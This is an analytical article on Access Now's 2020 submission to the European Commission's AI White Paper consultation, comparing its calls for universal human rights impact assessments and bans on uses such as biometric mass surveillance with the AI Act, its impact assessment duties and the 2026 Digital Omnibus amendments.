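# Access Now's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI

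## What the Commission proposed in 2020 and what Access Now filed

In June 2020 the digital rights organisation Access Now sent the European Commission a 15-page response to its White Paper on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts most EU laws. A White Paper sets out policy options before any bill exists, and the Commission had invited anyone to comment on this one. Access Now asked for an assessment of every AI system's effect on human rights, outright bans on some uses, and rules that did not depend on the Commission's division between high-risk AI and other AI. The EU adopted its AI Act four years later and kept a division by risk.

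### The White Paper

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020 to promote the use of AI and address the risks of certain uses. The paper did not cover military AI.

The Commission called the half of its plan about spreading AI an "ecosystem of excellence". It hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year in AI investment over the following decade, and it planned research and testing centres, university networks and a €100 million pilot fund. Every member state would have at least one innovation hub highly specialised in AI, where smaller firms could get help. An "Adopt AI programme" would help public bodies buy AI systems.

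The regulatory half was the "ecosystem of trust". EU laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already applied to the makers and users of AI, but the Commission saw weaknesses in those laws. Many AI systems are so opaque that a victim or an inspector cannot easily prove a breach. Safety law also focused on products when they go on sale, although software can change afterwards. The Commission concluded that the EU might need a new law specifically on AI.

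The Commission wanted the law to follow a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for a system depend on how much harm it is likely to do. It argued that strict rules for every system would burden companies disproportionately, especially small ones. Mandatory requirements would therefore apply only to high-risk applications, which the Commission proposed to identify with a two-part test.

The test had two conditions, and an application had to meet both. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks were to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which could include asylum, border control, the courts and social security. An application outside the listed sectors would normally fail the test. Second, the use itself had to be likely to create significant risks,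 such as legal or similar effects on someone's rights, a danger of injury, death or significant damage, or effects that people could not reasonably avoid. A hospital's appointment scheduling system was the Commission's example of an application that meets only the first condition, because a scheduling fault would not normally do enough harm to justify legislation.

The Commission proposed treating some uses of AI as high-risk in any sector. They included recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database), and other intrusive surveillance technologies.

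High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and would go through a check before reaching the market. Makers of all other AI would stay under existing law and could volunteer for a quality label. The Commission did not propose banning any uses, although it mentioned that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended a five-level scale with a complete ban at the top.

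The boundary was unclear even in the Commission's examples. The Commission used the automatic refusal of a credit card to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems, yet banking was not among the sectors it named. Whether the rules covered such a system would have depended on a list of sectors that did not yet exist.

### The consultation

The consultation covered support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. According to the European Commission's results page, it ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, extended from an original deadline of 19 May. It received more than 1,250 contributions. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, reports that 90% of participants in the online questionnaire feared that AI could violate fundamental rights. Only 42.5% wanted to confine new rules to high-risk applications, which was the White Paper's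 central design choice, and 30.6% were sceptical of doing so. Participants chose to respond, so these percentages do not describe Europeans at large.

Many respondents also attached position papers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues analysed 408 of these for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They took at most three main arguments from each paper, so their counts are minimums. The definition of "high-risk" drew the most comment. At least 74 papers called it unclear or in need of improvement, and many called a split into high and low too simple. At least 19 called the two-part test inadequate. The critics disagreed on a remedy. Some found the definition too broad, others found it too narrow, and at least six papers preferred the German five-level scale. Much of the dissatisfaction with the test came from respondents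 who wanted a better risk classification, whereas Access Now did not want the law to start from risk classification.

### Access Now and its six recommendations

Access Now works internationally on data protection, privacy and digital security. It gives technical help to people at risk, makes grants, campaigns, and runs the RightsCon conference. Access Now's *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020) lists two contacts. Fanny Hidvegi, its Europe policy manager, sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed to advise it. Daniel Leufer was a Mozilla Fellow hosted by Access Now. Hidvegi's membership of the group made the criticism somewhat more pointed, because the Commission had based its proposed requirements partly on the group's ethics guidelines.

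The submission has six recommendations:

1. Do not promote the indiscriminate uptake of AI.
2. Adopt a rights-based approach, which starts from people's rights and requires respect for them whatever the level of risk, and make human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) mandatory.
3. Outlaw the uses of AI that cannot be squared with fundamental rights, biometric mass surveillance among them.
4. Set up a centre of AI expertise in each country to support the regulators already at work there.
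5. Establish public registers of AI and automated decision-making systems.
6. Enforce high scientific standards.

Automated decision-making (ADM) means decisions that software makes or shapes, including simple rule-based programs that many engineers would not call AI. Access Now wrote "AI/ADM" through most of the text to cover both. It reasoned that a violation of rights depends much more on how an institution uses a technology than on which technology it is. This was a minority position. Renda and colleagues found at least 15 position papers that supported including ADM in the definition of AI and at least 37, mostly from business, that described the definition as already too broad.

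### The argument over uptake

One pillar of the 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI, which the Commission had drawn up with the member states, was to boost the uptake of AI by companies and public bodies. Access Now complained that the Commission repeated this "mantra" throughout the White Paper. It mainly cited a clause in which the Commission described lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". On that reasoning, trust is a means to adoption. Access Now called this "a complete reversal of priorities", arguing that the EU wanted more AI and was willing to make some effort on trustworthiness to get it. It said the EU should earn trust by putting fundamental rights ahead of global competitiveness. It also said the EU's main objective should be to avoid harms, whereas the White Paper referred to mitigating them.

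A good deal in the White Paper supports this reading. The European Commission expected a clear legal framework to build trust "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology", and it defended the voluntary label partly on the same ground. It also described an ecosystem of trust as "a policy objective in itself", which Access Now did not quote, although the same sentence goes on to mention giving citizens the confidence to take up AI. The charge seems fair as a description of emphasis, but less fair if it means that the Commission saw rights only as a means of increasing uptake, because the White Paper has several pages on discrimination, surveillance and the difficulty of getting redress.

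Access Now then said the Commission had failed to consider that some uses of AI are incompatible with fundamental rights however well they are managed, and that AI is not always the best solution to a problem. It therefore argued that the EU should judge benefits case by case and on evidence, promote AI that respects rights and demonstrably helps, and "actively oppose" AI that threatens rights or shows no real benefit. Under this rule, the EU would oppose even a harmless system if it were useless, and whoever wanted the system would have to show its benefit.

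Access Now's practical demand was that public buyers be required to compare AI with non-AI solutions, from the contract notice at the latest. It cited draft procurement guidelines by the World Economic Forum and the UK government's Office for AI, which advise buyers to focus on the problem and to consider another route if the tenders show that a non-AI solution would solve it better. The demand is the most workable part of the recommendation because it adds a step to a procedure that public bodies already follow and leaves them free to choose AI when it is the better option.

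Access Now was much vaguer about who should decide. It wrote that the people and communities affected must themselves make the decisions about investing in and promoting AI, with the involvement of experts in fields such as poverty, labour rights and discrimination, and that consulting those affected was not enough. It did not describe how a community would make these decisions.

Access Now also rejected the idea of an "AI race" against the United States and China, arguing that Europe could compete in some branches of AI while refusing to develop others. Its example was facial recognition, which it considered so threatening to rights that precaution should come before innovation.

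The Commission promoted the uptake of AI partly because it expected more precise diagnosis, more efficient farming, safer transport, cheaper public services and help with climate change. It also had economic reasons. Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. European firms were weak in consumer platforms, where most of the data then lay, but strong in industry, where the Commission expected much of the next wave of data to arise. It thought Europe might miss this opportunity if it hesitated. The Commission also considered it "essential" that administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI, and thought the technology mature enough for large-scale use in healthcare and transport.

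The Commission and Access Now were partly addressing different questions. Investment figures show how much money went into AI, but not whether a given system will help a hospital's patients, which is the kind of evidence Access Now was asking for. Access Now did not answer the economic argument that a region that builds little AI may end up buying systems made under other people's rules, and this part of its submission gave no examples of failed public AI projects. The two disagreed mainly about the default in the public sector. The Commission wanted public bodies to adopt AI rapidly, while Access Now thought that they, of all users, should take "the utmost precaution". It added that private companies supply the technology in most public-sector cases, and warned that such partnerships give these companies access to sensitive data and can weaken public ownership of vital resources.

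EDRi's *AI Consultation Response* (2020) is similarly cautious, opposing AI uptake in the public sector unless there is evidence of substantial benefits and stronger safeguards. Access Now belongs to EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, so this support is hardly independent. The Commission's public reaction was friendly and general. In a statement that appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, promised that the contributions would feed into a "balanced framework" from which everyone in the value chain could "reap the benefits of AI".

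### From the May draft to the June text

Access Now had published an 11-page draft in May. In *Trust and excellence*, a summary published just before the deadline, Access Now explained that it had released the draft and joined a number of events to encourage human rights experts and civil society groups to take part. Much of the wording is the same in both versions, including nearly all of the argument about uptake, although the point that AI may not be the best solution appears only in June. Between the two versions, Access Now became more ambitious on some points and gave ground on others.

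The draft had five recommendations, and the June version added a sixth, on public registers. Access Now had already asked in the draft for a public registry of AI systems in the public sector, but only in a single clause about contracts with private suppliers. In June, Access Now gave the request its own section, put forward jointly with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, and extended it to some private systems.

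Access Now expanded its demand for bans more than any other demand between May and June. In May it recommended banning only biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, though it also stated the general principle that the EU should stop any application whose harms no safeguard could repair. In June it applied that principle and listed eight kinds of use to ban, including predictive policing and lethal autonomous weapons.

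Access Now also turned a prohibition in its opening list into a positive request, but kept the substance. In the May draft's list, it told the EU not to set up an AI regulator, while in the June list it called for national centres of expertise. The body of the draft already proposed these centres, and in both versions Access Now gave them no regulatory powers. It did change their possible role from "leading" regulatory bodies in their work with new technologies to "aiding" them, which better fits a body without such powers.

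Access Now softened its position on publishing human rights impact assessments (HRIAs). The draft required all of them to be publicly viewable. The June text asks that they be "as public as possible" and allows a confidential appendix, which supervisory authorities can see, where secrecy is absolutely essential. Access Now kept the stricter rule for partnerships between public bodies and companies, arguing that trade secrets should not undermine the transparency of the state.

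Access Now also removed an inconsistency. One passage of the draft called for an HRIA for all applications in all domains, while another called for one for any system "determined to pose any risk", which would have required somebody to judge the risk before the assessment began. The June version kept only the universal duty and left the level of risk to be determined by the HRIA.

### The AI Act in outline

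The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, along with an *Impact Assessment* (2021), and the finished law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a short list of practices, places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and leaves most remaining AI systems without significant new obligations. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Earlier that year it had consulted on which systems count as high-risk, and the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis responded in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025).

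## Human rights impact assessments for every AI system

Access Now proposed a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for every AI system as an alternative to sorting systems by risk. An HRIA is a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights.

### The order of the proposal

Under Access Now's plan, the EU would first ban uses whose harms no safeguard or remedy could repair. For everything else, anyone who wanted to develop or deploy a system would have to show through a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) that it did not violate human rights. This requirement would cover "all applications in all domains", public and private. The findings would then determine the safeguards, with heavier duties for systems with more serious effects. Access Now accepted a risk-based approach only at this step, as a "secondary mechanism".

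Access Now's submission would shift the burden of proof to the maker or user of an AI system by requiring an explanation from the start. The White Paper would give makers obligations beyond existing law only if a use met the law's definition of high-risk.

Access Now proposed criteria for a human rights impact assessment and said the list needed further work. The method would have to be reliable and verifiable, and the assessor would have to repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. People affected by a system would be able to contest a finding that it was harmless. The assessor would record the risks and the measures taken against them, and publish as much as possible. Human rights experts and civil society groups would help write the criteria and take part in audits. Access Now also wanted notice to affected people to be mandatory, and agreed with the Council of Europe's human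 rights commissioner that public authorities should tell people without delay when an AI system's output has solely or significantly informed a decision about them.

Public bodies would also have to apply the legal tests of necessity and proportionality, under which an interference with a right must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. They would have to consider fundamental rights in every phase of procurement and write them into technical specifications. Access Now extended these additional duties to private companies whose algorithmic services people need in order to enjoy their rights. It took this category from a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Much of the detail on human rights impact assessments came from the same recommendation, but the Council of Europe had set those requirements for high-risk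 systems, while Access Now wanted them for all systems, wherever they were relevant.

An HRIA would also cover more than data protection law does. Access Now pointed out that AI can harm people through non-personal data and can harm whole communities, for example through over-policing. It added that EU law did not prohibit AI-driven discrimination on grounds such as financial status.

### The argument from the GDPR

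The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, makes that judgment itself. Access Now called this a significant loophole, because those responsible for a system can escape their duties by ignoring its risks. It feared that a rigid split between high-risk and low-risk AI would have the same result.

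The loophole is real but narrower than the submission implies. The GDPR names three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA, including large-scale monitoring of public areas, and national data protection authorities publish lists of others. The White Paper also differed from the GDPR on the point that mattered most to Access Now, because the law would list the high-risk sectors. Companies would have had little room to dispute whether their sector was high-risk, though they could still have argued that a particular use carried no significant risk.

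Access Now returned to the GDPR in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, an article from February 2021. Supporters of a risk-based AI law were citing the GDPR as a precedent. Access Now replied that the GDPR gives people rights over their data and obliges organisations to protect those rights, and that risk matters in only a few of its articles. It quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had said during the GDPR negotiations that people's rights "should be respected regardless of the level of the risks".

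This reading of the GDPR is right, but it does not support an HRIA for every system. The GDPR's rights of access and correction do not depend on risk, but its requirement for an impact assessment does. A law modelled on the GDPR would give people rights against every AI system but require assessments of only some. The data protection authorities had accepted risk as a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance", which is close to the secondary role Access Now gave it.

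### Whether rights and risk exclude each other

In the 2021 article, Access Now also objected to risk assessment on principle. It argued that a company assessing risk ends up weighing its own operations against other people's fundamental rights, which "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests".

EU law, however, allows most rights to be limited. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must be necessary and proportionate and must leave the essence of the right intact. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business. Only a few rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, are absolute. Access Now's standard for public bodies, necessity and proportionality, also involves weighing rights against other interests. It differs from a company's ordinary risk management because whoever interferes with a right must justify doing so, and because no benefit can justify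 destroying the right's core. In *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016), the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert similarly argues that the rights-based and risk-based approaches to data protection are more alike than the debate suggests.

Access Now also argued that talk of risk encourages lawmakers to add safeguards where only a ban will do. That is a good argument for bans, but a law organised by risk can include them, as the AI Act does. Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the AI Act* (2021), filed that August, proposed criteria for prohibiting a use of AI. These included a direct conflict with fundamental rights and a risk so severe that even a low probability of it would be intolerable. By then Access Now was using the language of both rights and risk, and the remaining dispute was about who has to prove what, and for which systems.

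### Automated gender recognition under the two approaches

Access Now cited automated gender recognition, software that guesses people's gender from their faces or other characteristics, as an example of a system whose harm is underestimated. It wrote that such software is widespread and that people usually consider it trivial, yet it systematically discriminates against trans and gender non-conforming people by assigning them the wrong gender.

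Suppose a shopping centre installs screens that guess the gender of passers-by and choose advertisements based on it. Retail was not among the sectors the Commission named, so the screens would probably have failed the first condition of the White Paper's test, whatever their effects. The special rule for remote biometric identification would not have applied because the screens do not identify anyone. A regulator might have treated them as an intrusive surveillance technology, but the Commission had not defined that phrase. The shopping centre would most likely have had no obligations beyond existing law. A hospital using the same software would have met the first condition, and the remaining question would have been whether misgendering a patient counts as a significant risk.

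Under the submission's proposals, the shopping centre would have to complete a human rights impact assessment before switching the screens on. A competent assessor would ask which people the software misclassifies. If the assessor failed to ask, trans visitors could contest the assessment. One of Access Now's proposed bans would prohibit using the software for essential services.

The example of automated gender "detection" supports Access Now's argument, because the harm has little to do with the sector. It is a weaker argument for human rights impact assessments. By February 2021 Access Now had concluded that the practice is fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and a use that can't be made acceptable needs a ban rather than an assessment.

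### How different an HRIA would be from risk screening

In a footnote, Access Now conceded that a human rights impact assessment might find "no risk to mitigate". For a harmless program, the assessment would then amount to a short risk screening. The submission also called for criteria for when a system significantly affects people. Following AlgorithmWatch, Access Now suggested considering the system's influence on people's life chances, the number of people affected, and whether decisions rest on correlation or causation. It contrasted recruitment software with traffic lights. These are criteria for grading risk, and the third would distinguish few systems, since most machine learning relies on correlations.

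Access Now's submission would have required a human rights impact assessment for every AI system, including those of companies outside the White Paper's listed sectors, which would have produced none under the White Paper. Other people could have disputed the findings. This would have meant an enormous number of assessments, especially as Access Now wanted to include simple rule-based programs. It proposed help for small firms but no short form for trivial systems.

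Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. Under the June 2020 submission, the developer or deployer would have had to make the case for its own system. Access Now warned in 2021 that companies have an interest in playing down risks so that they can develop products, and they have the same interest when they fill in an HRIA. Access Now's remedies were publicity, outside involvement in audits and the ability to contest the result. These would work where somebody outside the company notices a system and has the time to challenge it. The submission did not specify who would rule on a challenge.

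In the 2021 article, Access Now went further and called for assessments "by independent experts and regulators", before use and regularly afterwards. Independent assessors would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the article does not discuss who would find and pay them for every AI system in Europe. Access Now also kept its earlier model, repeating later in the article that the developer or deployer should bear the burden of proof.

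### The case for regulating only high-risk AI

The consultation gave the proposal little direct support. Fewer than half of the questionnaire respondents wanted to limit new rules to high-risk AI, but doubts about that limit are not requests for human rights impact assessments. At least six of the position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed asked for these assessments.

By contrast, 14 member states, including Denmark, France and Spain, argued in a joint paper of October 2020 that a high-risk classification should be the exception.

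In its impact assessment of April 2021, the Commission compared policy options including a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, and a general law on AI. Option 4 was a general law with mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk. The Commission rejected it as disproportionate because it would have imposed costs on the makers of systems that posed little danger. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It also considered letting providers assess the risk of their own systems, but decided to list the high-risk uses in the law. The Commission thought a new duty on users to carry out impact assessments was unnecessary, because most users of high-risk systems would have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway.

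Option 4 would have applied the same kind of requirements to every AI system, whereas Access Now wanted every system assessed and the safeguards scaled to the findings. The objection about cost still applies to the assessments. Access Now's own observation that regulators were short of staff and expertise strengthens that objection, since regulators would have to read what companies submit. The Commission's reason for not requiring users to carry out assessments was weaker, because a DPIA is mandatory only where an organisation processes personal data.

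### Access Now's narrower request in August 2021

By August 2021 Access Now considered the Commission's proposal "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. It no longer asked for an HRIA of every system and focused on the organisations that use AI systems, which the proposal called users and the final Act calls deployers. The Commission had placed most duties on providers, which develop AI systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own name. Access Now argued that providers cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use their systems, and cited a joint opinion in which the EU's data protection bodies made the same point. Where the GDPR required no DPIA, a user could buy and run a high-risk system without assessing it.

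As a modest remedy, Access Now proposed that every user of a high-risk system carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or, where the GDPR did not require one, a human rights impact assessment (HRIA). Access Now acknowledged that this would limit HRIAs to high-risk systems that process no personal data. A year earlier it had called data protection "a necessary but not sufficient tool", but it now accepted a DPIA as enough for most high-risk systems. The change was probably tactical, because once the Commission had published a risk-based bill, an amendment had a better chance than a different kind of law.

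### The assessment in Article 27

In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament went further than this request in one respect by asking nearly all deployers of high-risk systems for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even if they had already done a DPIA. The final Act kept the FRIA but required it of fewer deployers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* reproduces the duty as adopted in 2024. Deployers must meet it before they first use a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, policing and migration. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out a FRIA. The only other companies with this duty are those that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Other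 private employers that screen job applicants with AI therefore don't have to carry out a FRIA, although recruitment is on the list.

In the FRIA, the deployer describes how it will use the system, including how often and for how long. It identifies which groups of people the system is likely to affect and what harm they may suffer. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when any of this information changes.

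Several of Access Now's criteria appear here, including assessment before use, attention to affected groups, and updating. Access Now also demanded notice, and Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them. However, Article 27 does not require deployers to consult the people affected or let them contest the assessment, and it does not forbid the use of a system that does badly in the assessment. The shopping centre's screens would probably count as high-risk today, because Annex III covers software that uses biometric data to categorise people by protected characteristics. Their provider would have duties under the Act, but the shopping centre would not have to carry out a FRIA.

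Legal scholars have asked whether the FRIA is broad enough. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights in the EU Charter than the 23 the Act identifies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* interprets Article 27 as a minimum for public bodies, which would let national authorities demand stricter scrutiny before a system goes into use. It considers the duties on providers fully harmonised. If that is correct, a member state could still adopt something like Access Now's HRIA for its own public sector, but could not impose it on developers.

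### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states added an exemption, Article 6(3), for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work. Systems that profile people cannot qualify, which excludes most software that scores or ranks individuals.

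The provider decides whether its own system meets these conditions. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database, but it needs no approval. This is a smaller version of the loophole Access Now had found in the GDPR. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now and other groups, calls the exemption "a huge victory for industry lobbyists". The law still presumes that a listed system is high-risk and requires the provider to explain in writing why it is not, a feature it shares with the 2020 submission.

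### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

The Omnibus left the conditions in Article 6(3) unchanged. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they exempt under that article, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement and shortened the entry. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the nine items originally required. The Omnibus removed two, a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, but outsiders will no longer see why it thinks the condition applies. EDRi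 and its co-signatories therefore slightly overstate the change when they object that the reasons for an exemption will disappear from public view. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The FRIA survived, but a deployer may now refer to relevant sections of its DPIA, or copy them into the FRIA, where they already meet a requirement of Article 27. The AI Office, the Commission unit that helps to enforce the Act, will supply a template that allows for this. EDRi and its co-signatories accept that the change could avoid duplicate work, but fear that deployers will treat the DPIA as sufficient and skip the rest of the FRIA. The amended wording does not permit that, so the danger is weak enforcement. In August 2021, Access Now was itself willing to let a DPIA take the place of an HRIA.

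The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents. ENNHRI's *Statement on ensuring effective Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025), from the European network of national human rights institutions, describes these authorities' power under Article 77 to request and access documentation when their work requires it. They must now send such requests to the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers under other laws. This adds a step to one of the few outside checks on a deployer's assessment.

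The high-risk rules, including Article 27, will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

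The delay satisfied neither side. EDRi and its co-signatories wanted Parliament to reject the Omnibus and argued that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time.

The postponement may be permanent for some systems. When a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. European Union lawmakers made clear that new units of the same model are also exempt. A bank could therefore adopt an older credit-scoring model in 2028 and never have to carry out a FRIA for it, as long as the design stayed the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the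 design does not change.

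## The uses of AI that Access Now wanted banned

Access Now wanted the EU to ban eight uses of AI outright, without waiting for an impact assessment. The AI Act largely bans one of them and bans parts of four others.

### The test for a ban

Access Now used necessity and proportionality to identify uses of AI that no safeguard or remedy could fix. It set the same standards for impact assessments by public bodies. A measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve its aim equally well, and proportionate if the aim is important enough to justify the harm to the people whose rights it limits.

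Access Now rejected mass surveillance "no matter how efficient, cost effective or accurate it may become", because greater accuracy would reduce false matches without reducing the surveillance. For example, police looking for one wanted man might connect the cameras on a city's main square to face recognition software, which would measure every passing face and compare it with his photograph. If 20,000 people crossed the square in a day and the software wrongly matched one in a thousand, the police would get about 20 false alerts. A better program might cut that to two or none, but it would still measure 20,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people the police have no reason to suspect. The city could also use the same cameras to find out who came to a demonstration, and a more accurate program would identify more of them correctly.

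Access Now accepted targeted identity checks under clear laws and with remedies against abuse. It objected to scanning everybody, which it considered intrusive enough to violate human dignity as well as privacy, equality and freedom of assembly.

The test of necessity and proportionality supports a ban less decisively than Access Now suggested. Courts normally apply it to a particular measure in its circumstances. A court might reject permanent scanning of faces in a public square but allow an hour of it to find a kidnapped child. To justify banning both, Access Now needed to show that no aim could justify scanning a crowd, or that cameras installed for emergencies always end up in everyday use. It asserted the first point but did not discuss a case as hard as the kidnapped child. The AI Act later made an exception for such searches.

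### The eight proposals and the adopted text

The table compares the eight proposals with the Act as adopted in 2024. Article 5 contains the prohibitions (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Annex III contains most of the high-risk uses. A high-risk use is legal if the provider and deployer meet their duties.

| Use that Access Now wanted banned | Result | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
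| Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces or through wearable devices | Banned in part | Bans live identification by police in public spaces, with three exceptions, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. Other remote biometric identification is high-risk. |
| AI as the sole judge of access to essential public services, such as social security, policing and migration control | High-risk | Annex III covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, and many police and migration systems. |
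| AI that claims to detect emotion, mood, behaviour or sensitive traits, in essential services | Banned in part | Bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Bans the use of biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and disability are not on that list. |
| Predictions of behaviour that significantly affect people, as in predictive policing | Banned in part | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Other police assessments of a person's risk of offending are high-risk. |
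| AI at national borders, or tested on marginalised groups such as undocumented migrants | High-risk | Annex III covers lie detectors, risk assessments and tools for examining asylum and visa applications. |
| Autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that choose targets for lethal force | Outside the Act | Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act has no specific ban on such targeting by police. |
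| General-purpose scoring of citizens | Banned | Bans social scores, public or private, that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. |
| AI based on flawed science, such as reading emotions or sexual orientation from faces | Banned in part | Bans inferring sexual orientation from biometric data, and emotion recognition in the two settings above. It has no general ban on unscientific AI. |

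Several of the proposals are far too broad as written. "Use of AI systems at national borders" would include translation software and a program that predicts queues at passport control. A ban on significant predictions from past behaviour would end ordinary credit scoring, which uses people's repayment of earlier loans to estimate whether they will repay a new one. Access Now probably did not intend these results. Safeguards could deal with most of the risks in such systems, so these systems would not meet its own test for a ban. The second proposal is too narrow, because it applies only where AI decides alone. An agency could avoid the ban by having an official approve each result.

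This law was never likely to cover autonomous weapons. The White Paper had excluded military AI, and in 2021 the Commission left out uses that were exclusively military because a separate part of the EU treaties governs foreign and security policy.

### The demands on biometric mass surveillance

In support of the first proposal, Access Now argued that untargeted biometric scanning already broke EU law, whether the police, a school, a local council or a company did it. The Charter, the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police use personal data, all require such scanning to be necessary and proportionate, and Access Now thought it was neither. It added that the national laws behind these systems were often too weak to provide a legal basis or an effective remedy.

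If the practice was already illegal, a new ban might seem unnecessary. Access Now's answer was that existing law had not stopped member states from installing unlawful systems. It had joined a network of 44 civil society organisations in calling for an indefinite ban "in both law and practice", and much of what it demanded concerned practice:

- Member states should immediately halt biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, and abandon any planned laws that would allow it.
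- They should disclose all existing and planned systems, under the supervision of data protection authorities.
- The Commission should stop funding programmes that could contribute to such surveillance, including through Horizon 2020, then the EU's main research programme.
- It should review existing EU laws on biometrics and, where necessary, bring infringement proceedings, in which it can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law.

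Infringement proceedings were the quickest of these routes because they need no new legislation, but they require the Commission to agree with the complainant's reading of the law. The White Paper suggested that the Commission did not agree, since it treated remote biometric identification as a high-risk use that could be lawful under strict conditions.

### Support in the consultation

Few organisations called for a complete ban on remote biometric identification. Of the 408 position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed, 93 discussed the technology. At least 19 called for a ban on its use in public spaces, at least seven called for a moratorium, and at least 19 supported allowing it under strict conditions. Almost half of the papers in favour of a ban came from NGOs. Of the 34 business papers that discussed the technology, one called for a ban.

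Support was much wider in the online questionnaire. The European Commission reported that 28% of respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces. Another 29.2% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone used such systems there, and 15% would allow them only in certain cases and under conditions. Only 6.2% saw no need for further rules. Among individual citizens, 55.4% wanted a ban, compared with 29.5% of civil society organisations. Nearly everyone with an opinion wanted more regulation of some kind, which the Commission could cite for a partial ban as easily as Access Now could for a full one.

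### The open letter and the Commission's reply

In January 2021, three months before the Commission published its bill, EDRi, Access Now and about 60 other organisations sent the Commission an open letter, *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021). The letter is more cautious than Access Now's list. The signatories wanted explicit bans on biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. They asked for a ban or a moratorium on AI in migration control until independent assessors had checked the systems against human rights law, and for legal limits on its use in welfare decisions and in risk assessment in criminal courts.

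The signatories also gave reasons that the submission had left out. They argued that predictive policing repeatedly gives higher risk scores to poor, working-class, racialised and migrant communities. Apparently neutral data such as postcodes can stand in for race and reproduce a history of over-policing. The signatories added that such systems undermine the presumption of innocence, because the police come to suspect a person based on inferences about a group.

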